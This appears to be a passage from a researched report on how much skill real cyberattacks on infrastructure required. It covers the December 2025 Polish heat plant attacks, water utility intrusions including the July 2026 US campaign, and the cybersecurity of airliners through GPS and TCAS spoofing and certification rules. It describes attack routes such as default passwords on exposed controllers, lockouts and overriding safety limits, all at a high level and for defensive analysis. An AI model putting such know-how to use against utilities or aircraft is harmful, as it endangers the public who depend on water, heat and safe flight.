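The larger heat plant supplies nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska traced suspicious activity there back to March 2025, though it couldn't confirm that the same people were behind all of it. The intruders stole sensitive information and took a particular interest in the industrial controls. After what may have been nine months of access, they released malware to destroy data across the plant's internal network, but security software blocked it and the attack had no physical effect.

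The attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, went further in much less time. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that reconnaissance took 11 days. The attackers got in through a private mobile data network that energy companies had treated as secure. Around 7 a.m. on 29 December, they stopped the controllers for a steam turbine and the process water treatment equipment, then locked staff out by changing the passwords.

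According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, staff began recovery at about 7:30, resetting the controllers and reloading the programs from backups. The attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10 and disabled other network equipment to slow the repairs, but no customer lost heat or electricity. Some of the attackers' attempts on other devices failed because they hadn't studied the plant well enough.

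Sources disagree about how close Poland came to a blackout. In the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, ministers said the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity in midwinter. A senior Polish minister had earlier said Poland came "very close" to a blackout. But CERT Polska concluded that the national grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 wind and solar farms had stopped generating. The 500,000 figure closely matches the number of customers who get heat from the larger plant. Losing that plant's computers might have endangered their heating, which is different from a blackout. Because CERT Polska had examined the affected systems, its account of the grid deserves more weight than the ministers' summaries.

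Investigators also disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers overlapped with those of a group that Western officials link to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Britain and EU states formally blamed the FSB's Centre 16 in July 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), Dragos and the security company ESET had instead pointed with moderate confidence to Sandworm, the GRU unit behind the Ukrainian blackouts. CERT Polska did not say who attacked the smaller heat plant.

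### Difficulty or restraint?

Seven cases in sixteen years is a small number, given that well over 100,000 industrial devices are connected directly to the internet. One explanation is that such attacks are hard. In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer (2021) studied five Russian cyber operations against Ukraine and argued that attackers who gain speed, intensity or control tend to lose some of the other two, so their operations usually achieve less than they hoped. The 2016 blackout fits this argument well, because the attackers designed the operation to do more damage but it went wrong.

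The rival explanation for the small number of such attacks is that capable states hold back because they fear retaliation or want to save their access for a war. In February 2024, US agencies reported that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The agencies believed it was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. A group like this wouldn't appear in a list of outages, even if it were able to cause one. States can also limit the damage in attacks they do carry out. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) argued that Stuxnet's creators could have destroyed many more machines at once but chose to wear them out slowly so that Iran wouldn't discover the sabotage.

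But restraint can't explain the attacks that went ahead and fell short. The people who wrote the faulty relay tool in 2016 and those who released destructive malware at the larger Polish heat plant had already decided to use their tools. The attackers at Petro Rabigh may not have decided to cause an explosion, but they were clearly trying to control the safety system and failed.

After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia was bombing the power grid and had little reason to spare it from hackers. In April 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency team and ESET announced that they had stopped an attack on an energy company with a new version of the 2016 malware. That October, hackers caused an outage that coincided with missile strikes. The security company Mandiant attributed it to Sandworm in 2023 and found that the group might have had access to the control software for up to three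 months. If restraint were the main obstacle to such attacks, there should have been many more outages during the war. But Russia may not have bothered to hack substations that it could hit with missiles.

The record is also incomplete, which weakens any argument based on how few attacks are known. Petro Rabigh's first shutdown didn't prompt an outside investigation. At the smaller Polish heat plant, maintenance was under way and the operators blamed a contractor's mistake. They reported the stoppage only for information, and CERT Polska investigated because it had happened on the same day as the other attacks. The analysis took more than three months. Some unexplained faults elsewhere were probably attacks, though nobody knows how many. The missing cases are likely to be brief disruptions, because an explosion or a long blackout would be investigated.

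The cases suggest that short outages are rare more because attackers hold back than because the attacks are difficult, and that serious damage is even rarer because it is hard to cause. Several groups have shown that they can interrupt a service for hours or days after taking time to study it. Only Natanz and the German steel mill suffered extensive physical damage. The Natanz operation took years of work and a test site, and the damage at the mill may have been an accident.

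Restraint by attackers is also the less dependable protection. Poland was attacked in December 2025 even though it belongs to NATO. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) calls this the first purely destructive cyberattack on the country's energy sector. Criminals and activists are harder to deter than states, and some have already targeted water utilities.

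### The attacks compared

| Attack | Time inside beforehand | Specialised knowledge and testing | Physical effect | Consequences for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Natanz | Years for the whole operation | Exact equipment of one plant; reported tests on similar centrifuges | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced | None |
| German steel mill | Not public | Industrial controls and steel production; testing not public | Massive damage to the plant | None reported |
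| Ukraine, 2015 | More than six months | Three companies' control software; testing very likely | At least 27 substations switched off | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours |
| Ukraine, 2016 | At least two months | Grid protocols and local equipment; flawed relay tool | 200 megawatts lost | Part of Kyiv without power for a little over an hour |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia | About a year | Proprietary safety controllers; testing very likely | Two automatic shutdowns | None reported |
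| FrostyGoop, Lviv | About nine months | Local heating controllers; testing not public | Hot water stopped | More than 600 buildings or households without heat, for almost two days by one account |
| Polish wind and solar farms | At least three weeks at some sites | Several common types of controller; testing not public | Remote control lost, generation unaffected | None |
| Larger Polish heat plant | Possibly nine months | Detailed study of the internal network | None, because security software blocked the malware | None |
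| Smaller Polish heat plant | 11 days | Controllers studied from inside the network; testing not public | Turbine and water treatment stopped briefly | None; heating continued |

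## How much skill did the attacks on water systems take?

Activists and state-backed groups have stopped pumps, overflowed tanks and opened a dam valve with far less preparation than the Ukrainian blackouts needed. In most cases they found a controller or control screen on the public internet with a weak password or none. The attacker in the oldest well-documented case had the advantage of having worked on the system himself.

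### From Maroochy Shire to a Norwegian dam

Vitek Boden worked for the company that installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for Maroochy Shire Council in Queensland, Australia. After he left, he applied to the council for a job and it turned him down. Between late February and late April 2000, he sent radio commands to the council's pumping stations at least 46 times. Pumps did not run when they should have, and alarms did not reach the central computer. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

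*Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (Abrams and Weiss, 2008) describes how engineers at first blamed the failures on faults in a new system. Police eventually stopped Boden's car and found a laptop, a radio and a controller of the kind the council used. A court sentenced him to two years in prison. He needed inside knowledge more than hacking skill, and he had to stay within radio range, so the attack was remote only in a narrow sense.

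The best-known report of a hack on a water system may describe an operator's mistake. In February 2021, the sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, announced that someone had taken over an operator's screen at the water plant in Oldsmar. The intruder supposedly raised the setting for lye, which the plant adds in small amounts to make the water less acidic, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator saw the cursor move and changed the setting back. In 2023 the former city manager called the episode a "non-event" and said the operator had probably caused it by mistake. The FBI said it had not been able to confirm a targeted intrusion. Oldsmar is therefore poor evidence of what hackers can do, though people still cite it as a near miss.

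In November 2023, a group called CyberAv3ngers, which the US government ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, began attacking controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics. The devices were exposed to the internet, and many still had the manufacturer's default password. At a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, the attackers put an anti-Israel message on a controller's screen. Staff had to halt pumping for a time and run the system by hand, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The attackers chose victims by the brand of their equipment, and a rural water scheme in Ireland that used the same brand lost its supply for two days.

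*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA and other agencies, 2026) reports at least 75 compromised Unitronics devices. The attackers defaced screens and, on some devices, also replaced the working program with their own.

Pro-Russian activists have used similar openings. In January 2024, Cyber Army of Russia Reborn got into the controls of utilities in three small Texas towns. Wright testified to a US House committee that storage tanks overflowed and tens of thousands of gallons of water were lost. US agencies consider such groups less sophisticated than state hackers. According to the Virginia Department of Health's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month*, these groups look for poorly protected remote-desktop connections to industrial equipment, and some of their attacks have caused physical damage.

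In April 2025, hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, and left it open for about four hours before anyone noticed. The owner thought they had got in through a weak password. The valve released roughly 500 litres a second more than the required minimum flow, but the riverbed could carry about 20,000 litres a second, so the water endangered nobody. The head of Norway's police security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers and said such operations were meant to spread fear. The size of the valve limited the harm, and the same password protecting the controls of a large floodgate above a village would have been much more dangerous.

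### The American attacks of July 2026

On the morning of 27 July 2026, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped. The town asked its roughly 1,700 residents to save water and drew on a storage tank. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*).

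Attackers hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported nine more in Michigan. The consequences varied. Maple Plain, Minnesota, briefly declared a state of emergency. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* reports that the attack on Plymouth, a much larger Minnesota city, affected two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* (2026) reports that the township lost remote monitoring but kept water and sewer service. New Jersey's affected utilities sent staff to run the equipment by hand and lost no service.

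Clayton County, outside Atlanta, had a more serious problem. A pumping station failed in the middle of the night, and officials told residents to boil their water. Minnesota issued no boil-water notices, according to the security company Field Effect.

FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert dated 30 July, explains why the attacks had different effects. The attackers reached two models of Rockwell controller over the internet, then changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses so that the utility's staff could no longer connect. If a controller only monitored equipment, the process could continue without it. If it ran a pump, the outcome depended on what the pump did and whether staff could take over manually. Victims reported lost pressure and flooding to the FBI.

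CISA (2026) warned on the same day that the attackers were targeting utilities of all sizes, in some cases through forgotten cellular modems. Many of the devices had no protection beyond an unchanged default login. The security company LevelBlue (2026) points out that attackers can cause this kind of disruption with ordinary engineering software and public technical information. A technician who programs such controllers would already have most of the necessary skill.

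The attacks required little skill, which makes the scale of the campaign less surprising. Once attackers know how to lock the owner out of one controller, they can do the same to every exposed device of that model. Rob Lee, who runs Dragos, told NPR he couldn't recall another time when so many targets had suffered operational effects at once. He also knew of victims outside the water sector.

The count grew over the following weeks. The FBI had reports from at least seven states by 30 July, and ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) reported possible intrusions in a dozen by 4 August. Later in August, CISA said it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water-sector systems during July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) equates systems with utilities, but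 one utility can own several exposed systems. The figure also covers systems that attackers targeted, whether or not they did damage.

CISA said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. SecureWorld goes further and describes them as largely attempts at reconnaissance and access, which doesn't fit the flooding and lost pressure that utilities reported to the FBI. CISA's own July alert also mentioned boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations". The attacks clearly had physical effects in some places, but these were local and mostly brief. No agency has reported an injury or a widespread loss of supply.

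A few intruders did something harder than locking out the owner. At least one organisation hit in July found that someone had altered the control programs at several of its sites. The advisory that the FBI, CISA and other agencies updated four days before the Minnesota attacks began describes a more worrying case from earlier in 2026, at an American site in an unnamed industry. Attackers there installed a program that kept the controller's normal functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits.

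The agencies also found changes that disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could have become dangerous without warning. Unlike changing a password, making such changes requires some understanding of the victim's process. Even so, the agencies reported only operational disruption and financial loss from that campaign.

### Was it Iran, and did the attackers use AI?

The agencies attribute the earlier campaign to hackers affiliated with Iran, who probably stepped up their attacks because of the war with the United States and Israel. They have been more cautious about attributing the late July attacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, citing several officials, that US intelligence agencies had assessed that Iran was likely behind the Minnesota attacks. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, told PBS that she would be "shocked" if Iran wasn't responsible. An unnamed expert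 told NPR that intelligence linked the activity to the Revolutionary Guard, and called the attacks opportunistic.

But the FBI and EPA named no culprit in their alert, and TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* still described the attribution as uncertain in late August. The FBI declined to comment on the matter in September, according to *FBI working with private sector and US allies* (Combs, 2026). By mid-August, neither Iran nor its best-known hacker groups had claimed the attacks, although such groups often seek publicity. LevelBlue notes technical similarities with the Iranian campaign, but the July advisory lists different Rockwell models from the two in the FBI and EPA alert. Iran remains the most likely suspect, but the public evidence consists mainly of statements by anonymous officials, the timing of the attacks and their resemblance to the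 Iranian campaign.

A claim of responsibility wouldn't prove much anyway. In June, the Iran-linked group Handala said it had breached California Water Service and published five gigabytes of data as proof. Citing unnamed "local sources", it said about 20,000 customers had lost water, but it denied causing the outage and blamed the company's own security staff. Combs reports the group's statement without confirming that the outage happened.

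No public evidence shows that AI played any part in the July attacks. Neither the FBI and EPA alert nor CISA's alert of the same day mentions it. At a conference in September, the FBI's Jason Bilnoski said that criminals were already using AI to make attacks more efficient. He was answering a question about the bureau's approach, asked amid the water attacks, but an FBI official later clarified that he hadn't been referring to them directly. Speaking about attacks in general, Dana Simberkoff of the software company AvePoint told SecureWorld that AI helps attackers find exposed devices and work faster, but added that "the vulnerabilities were already there".

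The attackers had no obvious need for AI, since people had broken into water controllers in much the same way in 2023. They could still have used it without leaving evidence on the controllers, for example by asking a chatbot how to use engineering software. Investigators have found that attackers used AI in other cases, including for the scripts aimed at Siemens controllers in August and in an intrusion at a water utility near Monterrey, Mexico, that Small Wars Journal (2026) describes.

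### Why control of a pump seldom means poisoned water

To contaminate water with a chemical remotely, an intruder would generally have to make the plant add too much of something it already uses, such as chlorine to kill germs or lye to reduce acidity. Dosing pumps add these chemicals, and each pump has a maximum rate, so changing a setting from 100 to 11,100 doesn't make the pump run 111 times as fast. A plant can also set limits in its software. An intruder who controls the software may be able to change those limits, but would have to visit the plant to change the size of the pump.

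The pump can also draw on only a limited amount of chemical. At many plants, it draws from a small "day tank" that workers refill from bulk storage. *Recommended Standards for Water Works*, a design guide that many US states follow, advises that this tank hold no more than a 30-hour supply.

For a rough estimate of how much this helps, suppose a pump could empty a full day tank in one hour, which is far faster than most can. The water treated in that hour would get 30 times the normal dose. If it then mixed evenly in a reservoir with 23 hours' worth of properly treated water, the average dose would be a little over twice the normal level. Real reservoirs mix less evenly, so some customers might get considerably more. A plant without a day tank or much storage would have less protection.

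Storage also gives people time to notice tampering. At Oldsmar, officials said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and would have passed other checks on the way. Plants measure acidity and chlorine with sensors, whose displayed readings an intruder can falsify, but staff also take samples by hand, which an intruder can't alter remotely. Chris Hughes, who runs the water system in Cavendish, Vermont, with one other operator, told NPR that poisoning the water remotely might be difficult. He was more concerned that rapid changes in pressure could burst a pipe.

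The same storage keeps taps running when a pump stops, because a water tower supplies the houses below it by gravity. ASIS International reports that a tower holding about two days of water prevented a loss of service during the July attacks. Most water systems are also not connected to neighbouring systems. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) contrasts this with the electricity grid, where an attack on transmission lines could affect several states at once. To cut off water across a region, an attacker would have to disrupt many separate utilities and keep them all from recovering.

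### Where the protection is thin

Underdosing is easier to cause than overdosing. Switching off a chlorine pump takes one command, and the limits on pump size and tank volume don't prevent it. The plant then depends on someone noticing that the chlorine is too low. If the alarm passes through the same controller as the pump, an intruder may be able to silence it, as attackers did in the case from earlier in 2026.

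Hand sampling would still reveal the problem, but small plants do less of it. US rules require plants that treat river or lake water to measure disinfectant continuously if they serve more than 3,300 people. Smaller ones may instead take one to four samples a day. A community system with 1,000 customers or fewer may test for bacteria only once a month.

A loss of pressure can contaminate water even if nobody tampers with the chemicals. At full pressure, water leaks out through cracks in the pipes, but when the pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep in. The FBI and EPA warned of this in July, and it is the usual reason for a boil-water notice after a pump fails. Boiling kills germs but doesn't remove most chemicals, and it only helps people who hear about the notice in time.

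Sewage systems lack some of these protections. A full water tower can keep supplying drinking water for a while after a pump stops, but when a sewage pump stops, sewage keeps arriving until the station overflows, as it did at Maroochy. An attacker needs no knowledge of chemistry to cause an overflow, which mainly endangers rivers and people who touch the water.

Gessner and colleagues (1994), in *Acute Fluoride Poisoning from a Public Water System*, studied an accidental overdose in the Alaskan village of Hooper Bay, where several safeguards failed together. An estimated 296 people fell ill, and one died. Gessner and colleagues blamed an unreliable control system, a fault that let concentrated fluoride enter the well, and a failure to monitor the fluoride level and respond to high readings. An intruder would have much less to overcome at a plant in that condition than at a well-run one, but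 probably couldn't tell remotely which kind of plant it was.

An attack may also harm some people quickly even if the water stays clean. In testimony to Congress titled *Research-Driven Resilience*, Corman said that attacks on water utilities could worsen outcomes for heart patients, and even cause deaths, "within minutes". A hospital that loses water may have to turn patients away or stop some treatments, and low pressure makes fire hydrants less useful. None of the July attacks is known to have caused a death in this way, but a water tower with two days' supply doesn't help a hospital if the pump serving its building fails.

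Small utilities tend to have the weakest defences, but an attacker could disrupt many of them and still affect only a small part of the population. According to the Congressional Research Service, 81% of community water systems in the United States serve 3,300 people or fewer, and together these systems supply only 7% of customers.

Some large utilities have serious weaknesses too, even though they can afford security specialists. In 2024, the EPA's inspector general assessed 1,062 systems that each serve at least 50,000 people and found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities in 97 of them, which together supply about 26.6 million people. The assessment covered what was visible from outside, so it doesn't show that an intruder could have reached the treatment controls. The EPA also said that year that more than 70% of the systems it had recently inspected were violating basic legal requirements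 for risk assessments and emergency plans.

Most of the weaknesses that attackers used in July are cheap to fix. A utility can take the controller off the public internet, change its password and keep a clean copy of its program. But towns where one or two people run the whole system have difficulty finding someone to do this. A new group, the Water Watch Center, has begun to help. In November, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) reported on its first round of support. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told NPR that he had kept remote-access technology out of his own plant because updating and securing it would take too much time, money and expertise.

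## Can an airliner be compromised from a distance?

A regulator must approve an airliner's design, including how its networks are separated, before it can carry passengers, whereas a small water utility can put a controller on the internet without anyone checking its password. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (July 2026) states that there had been no reports of a successful cyberattack on avionics, the electronic systems used to control, monitor and operate an aircraft.

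Radio interference is far more common. In some parts of the world, airliners receive false or overpowering signals every day. These can mislead the aircraft's instruments without anyone breaking into an onboard computer.

### Three networks on one aircraft

Engineers usually divide an airliner's systems into three domains, which GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2020) describes in detail. The aircraft control domain contains the flight controls, navigation, air traffic communications and safety systems such as smoke detection. The airline information domain contains maintenance systems and the pilots' electronic flight bag, a device that holds charts and manuals. The passenger domain contains entertainment screens and cabin internet. Designs vary widely between aircraft models.

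The separation is strictest between the cabin and the flight controls. The flight controls need no input from the cabin, so designers can send the aircraft's position to the seat-back map over a one-way link. The airline domain is harder to isolate because it has to exchange data with the ground. Older aircraft mostly use a one-way wiring standard from 1977, while many newer ones have a two-way network that gives maintenance crews detailed information about the condition of components.

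Some links do reach the control domain. Maintenance staff have to load new software into the avionics, for example. A switch in the wheels blocks uploads unless the aircraft's weight is resting on them, which prevents uploads in flight, but it can't detect malicious software loaded on the ground. Airlines also use a text system called ACARS to send flight plans to the flight management system, the computer that manages the route. In 2020, vendors were developing electronic flight bags that could send instructions to that computer in flight.

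Firewalls protect some of these boundaries. Security experts have warned that hackers could breach onboard firewalls if the flight controls and entertainment system shared wiring and routers (Claims Journal, 2015).

An intruder who reached the control domain would still face redundant equipment. The Airbus A320 family controls pitch and roll with five main computers of two different designs, running separately developed software. The difference in design matters because engineers plan redundancy mainly for random faults, which rarely strike every computer at once, while an attacker could corrupt every copy of the same program. Attacking the other design would require a second method. If all five computers failed, the pilots could still steer to some extent through mechanical links to the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser.

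Pilots can also disconnect the autopilot, compare their displays with standby instruments and ask controllers for help, but they can't always recover. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor on each. Nobody had hacked either aircraft, but the accidents show how dangerous false data can be when flight-control software acts on it.

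### Chris Roberts and the entertainment system

In 2015, an FBI agent applied for a warrant to search the equipment of Chris Roberts, an American security researcher. According to the agent's affidavit, Roberts said that 15 to 20 times between 2011 and 2014, he had broken into aircraft entertainment systems during flights. On one flight, he supposedly reached a computer that manages engine thrust and made the aircraft move sideways.

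Roberts told WIRED that the affidavit took his remarks out of context. He had earlier told the magazine that he had interfered with flight controls only in a simulation. Boeing said its entertainment systems were isolated from flight and navigation systems. The affidavit also described signs of tampering with equipment near Roberts' seat on a later flight. He denied tampering with it, and prosecutors never charged him.

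The affidavit is evidence of what Roberts told the FBI, and perhaps that he accessed entertainment equipment. No public flight record confirms that the plane moved sideways. Even if the story were true, it wouldn't show that anyone could do the same from the ground, because Roberts had to sit on the aircraft and plug a laptop into a box under a seat.

### The parked Boeing 757

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried a remote attack on an old Boeing 757 it had bought for the purpose. AIN (2018) reported that the test began at Atlantic City airport on 19 September 2016, and that within two days the team had "established a presence" on the aircraft without having anyone on board.

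Robert Hickey, who ran the programme, said that his team got in through radio communications but that the details were classified. He told Defense Daily that the aircraft was on the ground during testing. CBS News' *Experts working with Homeland Security hacked into Boeing 757* quotes him as saying that the team used "typical stuff that could get through security".

Boeing, which reportedly took part, said the test had found no cyber vulnerabilities in the 757 or any of its other aircraft. Business Insider's *A Boeing 757 was hacked and now DHS is worried more planes* reports that, according to Boeing, the team couldn't take control of the flight systems.

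Hickey's account and Boeing's denial that flight control was compromised can both be true. A presence might mean access to a communications computer, which is much less than control of the rudder. In the 757, cables link the pilots' controls to the hydraulics that move the main control surfaces, so an intruder in its computers would probably have to work through the autopilot or mislead the crew.

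This is still the strongest of the three public claims, because a team entered a real aircraft remotely. The public doesn't know which system the team entered, what preparation the attack needed, or whether it would work in flight. Fortune (2018) described government documents, released later, including a presentation that called an airline breach "a matter of time". That forecast doesn't supply the missing test results.

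### The Boeing 787 code

In September 2018, Ruben Santamarta, a researcher at the security company IOActive, used a Google search to find software files for the Boeing 787's core network on a publicly accessible Boeing server. *Arm IDA And Cross Check* (Santamarta, 2019) describes how, without an aircraft, he combined these files with patents, manuals and other public documents to work out how the system operated.

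He reported numerous memory flaws in a component that supports maintenance and the electronic flight bag. According to press coverage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Software Vulnerabilities in the Boeing 787* (2019), he claimed that a hacker could use them to gain a foothold in a restricted part of the aircraft's network. He theorised that an attacker might then move on towards more sensitive systems, but Smithsonian Magazine reported that he couldn't pursue this without access to an aircraft.

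Boeing replied that IOActive had examined only one part of the network with "rudimentary tools". Professional Security's *Boeing 787 leaked code exposes security flaw* reports that the company tried to exploit the flaws in a laboratory and on a 787 in flight mode, and found that other defences stopped the attack. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said it was satisfied with the assessment, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Boeing 787 jet entertainment system software vulnerable to hacking, engineer says*.

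Santamarta maintained on his website, Reversemode (2022), that he had acknowledged the limits of his work and asked for third-party verification. He also said he had evidence that the aircraft's data domains weren't physically isolated. But domains can share equipment and still have effective barriers between them, so such evidence alone doesn't show that an attacker could reach the controls.

Boeing's tests on a real 787 are better evidence than a study of one component for judging whether an attacker could reach the flight controls. But Boeing was defending its own product, and outsiders have no published test record to check. Boeing's answer is also consistent with the component having the flaws Santamarta described and the aircraft relying on its other defences.

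### False navigation signals

An attacker who transmits false radio signals doesn't have to cross these internal boundaries. Aircraft receive signals from satellites, ground stations and each other, and many of the older systems can't check who sent them. Jamming drowns out a real signal, while spoofing imitates one so that the receiver calculates a false position or time.

GPS jamming and spoofing have become common near conflict zones. IATA, the airline trade association, reported that losses of GPS signal rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. OPSGROUP, an association of flight operations staff, estimated that spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day in August 2024, up from 300 at the start of that year. Governments around the Baltic told the UN's aviation agency that interference had affected almost 123,000 flights in their region in the first four months of 2025. Most of the affected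 flights continued safely.

An airliner that loses GPS can still navigate using inertial sensors that track its movement, and crews can use ground beacons and radar guidance from controllers. But spoofing can cause errors in other systems that rely on GPS. OPSGROUP has described crews receiving false warnings to pull up from terrain, and one Boeing 777 crew near Baghdad that had to ask controllers for the time and their position. Repeated false warnings are dangerous because pilots may begin to distrust real ones.

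Interference can also close a route. Finnair stopped flying to Tartu, Estonia, for about a month in 2024 because landing procedures there depended on GPS. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* attributes more than 230 delayed departures to spoofing around Dallas in 2022. The FAA has no continuous monitoring that would detect all such interference as it happens, so it investigates after someone reports a problem. Officials told GAO that budget constraints were a key reason for the lack of monitoring.

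The worst accident linked to GPS interference was the crash of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight in December 2024, which killed 38 people. The aircraft lost GPS near Grozny and failed to land there. Russian air defence missiles then damaged it, and it crashed in Kazakhstan. The loss of GPS made the crew's situation harder, but the missile damage was the more direct cause of the crash.

### False messages and false aircraft

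Text messages between aircraft and the ground have similar weaknesses. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that an attacker could send a false message cancelling a clearance, which might delay a flight or make it unsafe. A pilot who doubts a message can check it by radio, but an attacker may also be able to jam the voice channel.

Senator Ron Wyden called these communications "incredibly insecure" in Claims Journal's *US Aircraft Communications With FAA 'Incredibly Insecure,' Senator Says* (2026). That is a fair description of systems that lack encryption and ways to verify the sender, but someone who can forge a message can't necessarily fly the aircraft. The FAA agreed with all nine of GAO's recommendations.

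Other systems accept false signals too. Aircraft broadcast their positions through ADS-B, which has no encryption or authentication, so an attacker could make "ghost" aircraft appear on a display. Researchers have also shown that they can imitate the radio beams that guide aircraft to a runway. A crew that can see the runway can easily spot false guidance, but GAO considers it a potential safety hazard, particularly in fog or darkness.

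The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) deserves more attention because pilots are trained to follow its instructions immediately, even when they conflict with a controller's. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to determine their distance and altitude. If a collision looks likely, it issues an instruction to climb or descend.

TCAS measures distance by how long a reply takes, so a forger has to time a false reply to within microseconds. Giacomo Longo of the University of Genoa and colleagues showed in 2024 that they could do this in a laboratory with commercially available radio equipment. They created false aircraft that triggered instructions to climb or descend. They also found that someone imitating a ground station could switch off those instructions on systems with older transponders.

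In January 2025, CISA published an advisory on both weaknesses, saying that the attacks needed very specific conditions and were unlikely outside a laboratory. Newer equipment can stop an attacker from switching off the instructions, but the agency had no fix for the false aircraft.

Either attack would usually need something else to go wrong before it caused a collision. Switching off TCAS would matter only if controllers and pilots had already let two aircraft get too close. A false instruction could move an aircraft towards real traffic, but a working TCAS should then warn about that traffic. In March 2025, several crews approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport received alerts about aircraft that weren't there, and some broke off their landings. Senator Ted Cruz later said government tests of anti-drone equipment had caused the alerts. The crews landed safely, but the episode showed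 that unwanted signals can affect TCAS outside a laboratory.

All these attacks need a transmitter within range of the aircraft or its ground equipment. An AI system on a distant server would need a person to put one there or would have to take over suitable equipment already in place. Each signal affects only a limited area or a particular aircraft, so interfering with flights across a continent would take many transmitters, which states at war already operate.

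### What regulators require

Certification addresses onboard computers more directly than it does old radio protocols. The main industry standard is DO-326A, whose European equivalent is ED-202A. A manufacturer following it identifies the ways an attacker could affect safety, assesses how serious each would be, adds protections and produces evidence that they work. The standard does not prescribe specific protections.

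The FAA has mostly applied cybersecurity requirements through special conditions, which are rules for a particular aircraft design with a new feature that the ordinary regulations don't cover. PolicyRisk's *FAA Adds Cyber Rules for Luxury Jet Networks* (2026) summarises one for a modified Dassault business jet. The design must either isolate its systems from unauthorised sources inside the aircraft or protect them electronically, so physical separation isn't required. PolicyRisk's *FAA Issues Cyber-Security Rules for Vintage Boeing 757s* (2026) describes another for an upgrade that connects 757-200s to outside networks, which can bring new risks to an aircraft decades after it was built because it wasn't designed for such connections.

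In August 2024, the FAA proposed replacing many of these case-by-case conditions with standing rules for large aircraft, engines and propellers. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog on security regulation, noted on 1 June that the agency hadn't yet sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval. The rules were still a proposal when GAO reported in July. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) added similar requirements to its certification standards for large aircraft in 2020.

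Approval depends heavily on what manufacturers tell the regulator. In 2020, GAO found that FAA inspectors relied on the applicant to identify and explain weaknesses rather than searching system diagrams themselves. The FAA also had no guidance on independent security testing and rejected a recommendation to consider periodic tests of aircraft already in service. By 2026, GAO judged that the FAA's current and proposed certification processes, taken together, matched all the key security practices it had identified. This is encouraging, but GAO assessed the procedures, not how well a particular aircraft would withstand an attack.

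Europe's Part-IS rules require manufacturers, airlines, maintenance companies and other aviation organisations to manage information security risks that could affect aviation safety, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The rules began to apply to some organisations in October 2025 and to most of the rest in February 2026.

In September 2025, a ransomware attack disabled check-in and boarding software supplied by Collins Aerospace. Staff at Heathrow, Brussels, Berlin and other airports had to process passengers by hand, and Brussels asked airlines to cancel about half of one day's departures. The attack hit only ground systems and did not affect aircraft controls or air traffic control. Attackers can therefore stop people from flying without breaching the better-protected computers on an aircraft.

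### Slower attacks and slower repairs

Certification slows an attacker in several ways. Flight-critical software is tested extensively, which removes some of the flaws an intruder might use. The equipment is specialised and expensive. DHS could buy an airliner to practise on, but Santamarta couldn't, so he had to stop at theory. Equipment also varies between models and even between airlines, so a method developed for one aircraft may fail on another with a different network.

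The same controls delay repairs. Industry officials told GAO in 2020 that changing one line of safety-critical flight software could take a year and cost about $1 million because of the testing and review. If researchers published a serious flaw, attackers could begin studying it before a fix was approved.

Even a simple physical fix can take a long time. In January 2025, Canada's aviation authority ordered a correction for certain Bombardier business jets whose network connections lacked adequate locks. National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) reports that the FAA first sent its order directly to owners and operators, then issued a formal rule in February 2026. The rule gave owners six months from 4 March to fit the locks, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Orders Airplane Wi-Fi Locks to Foil Sky-High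 Hackers* (2026). The last deadline came almost 20 months after the Canadian order.

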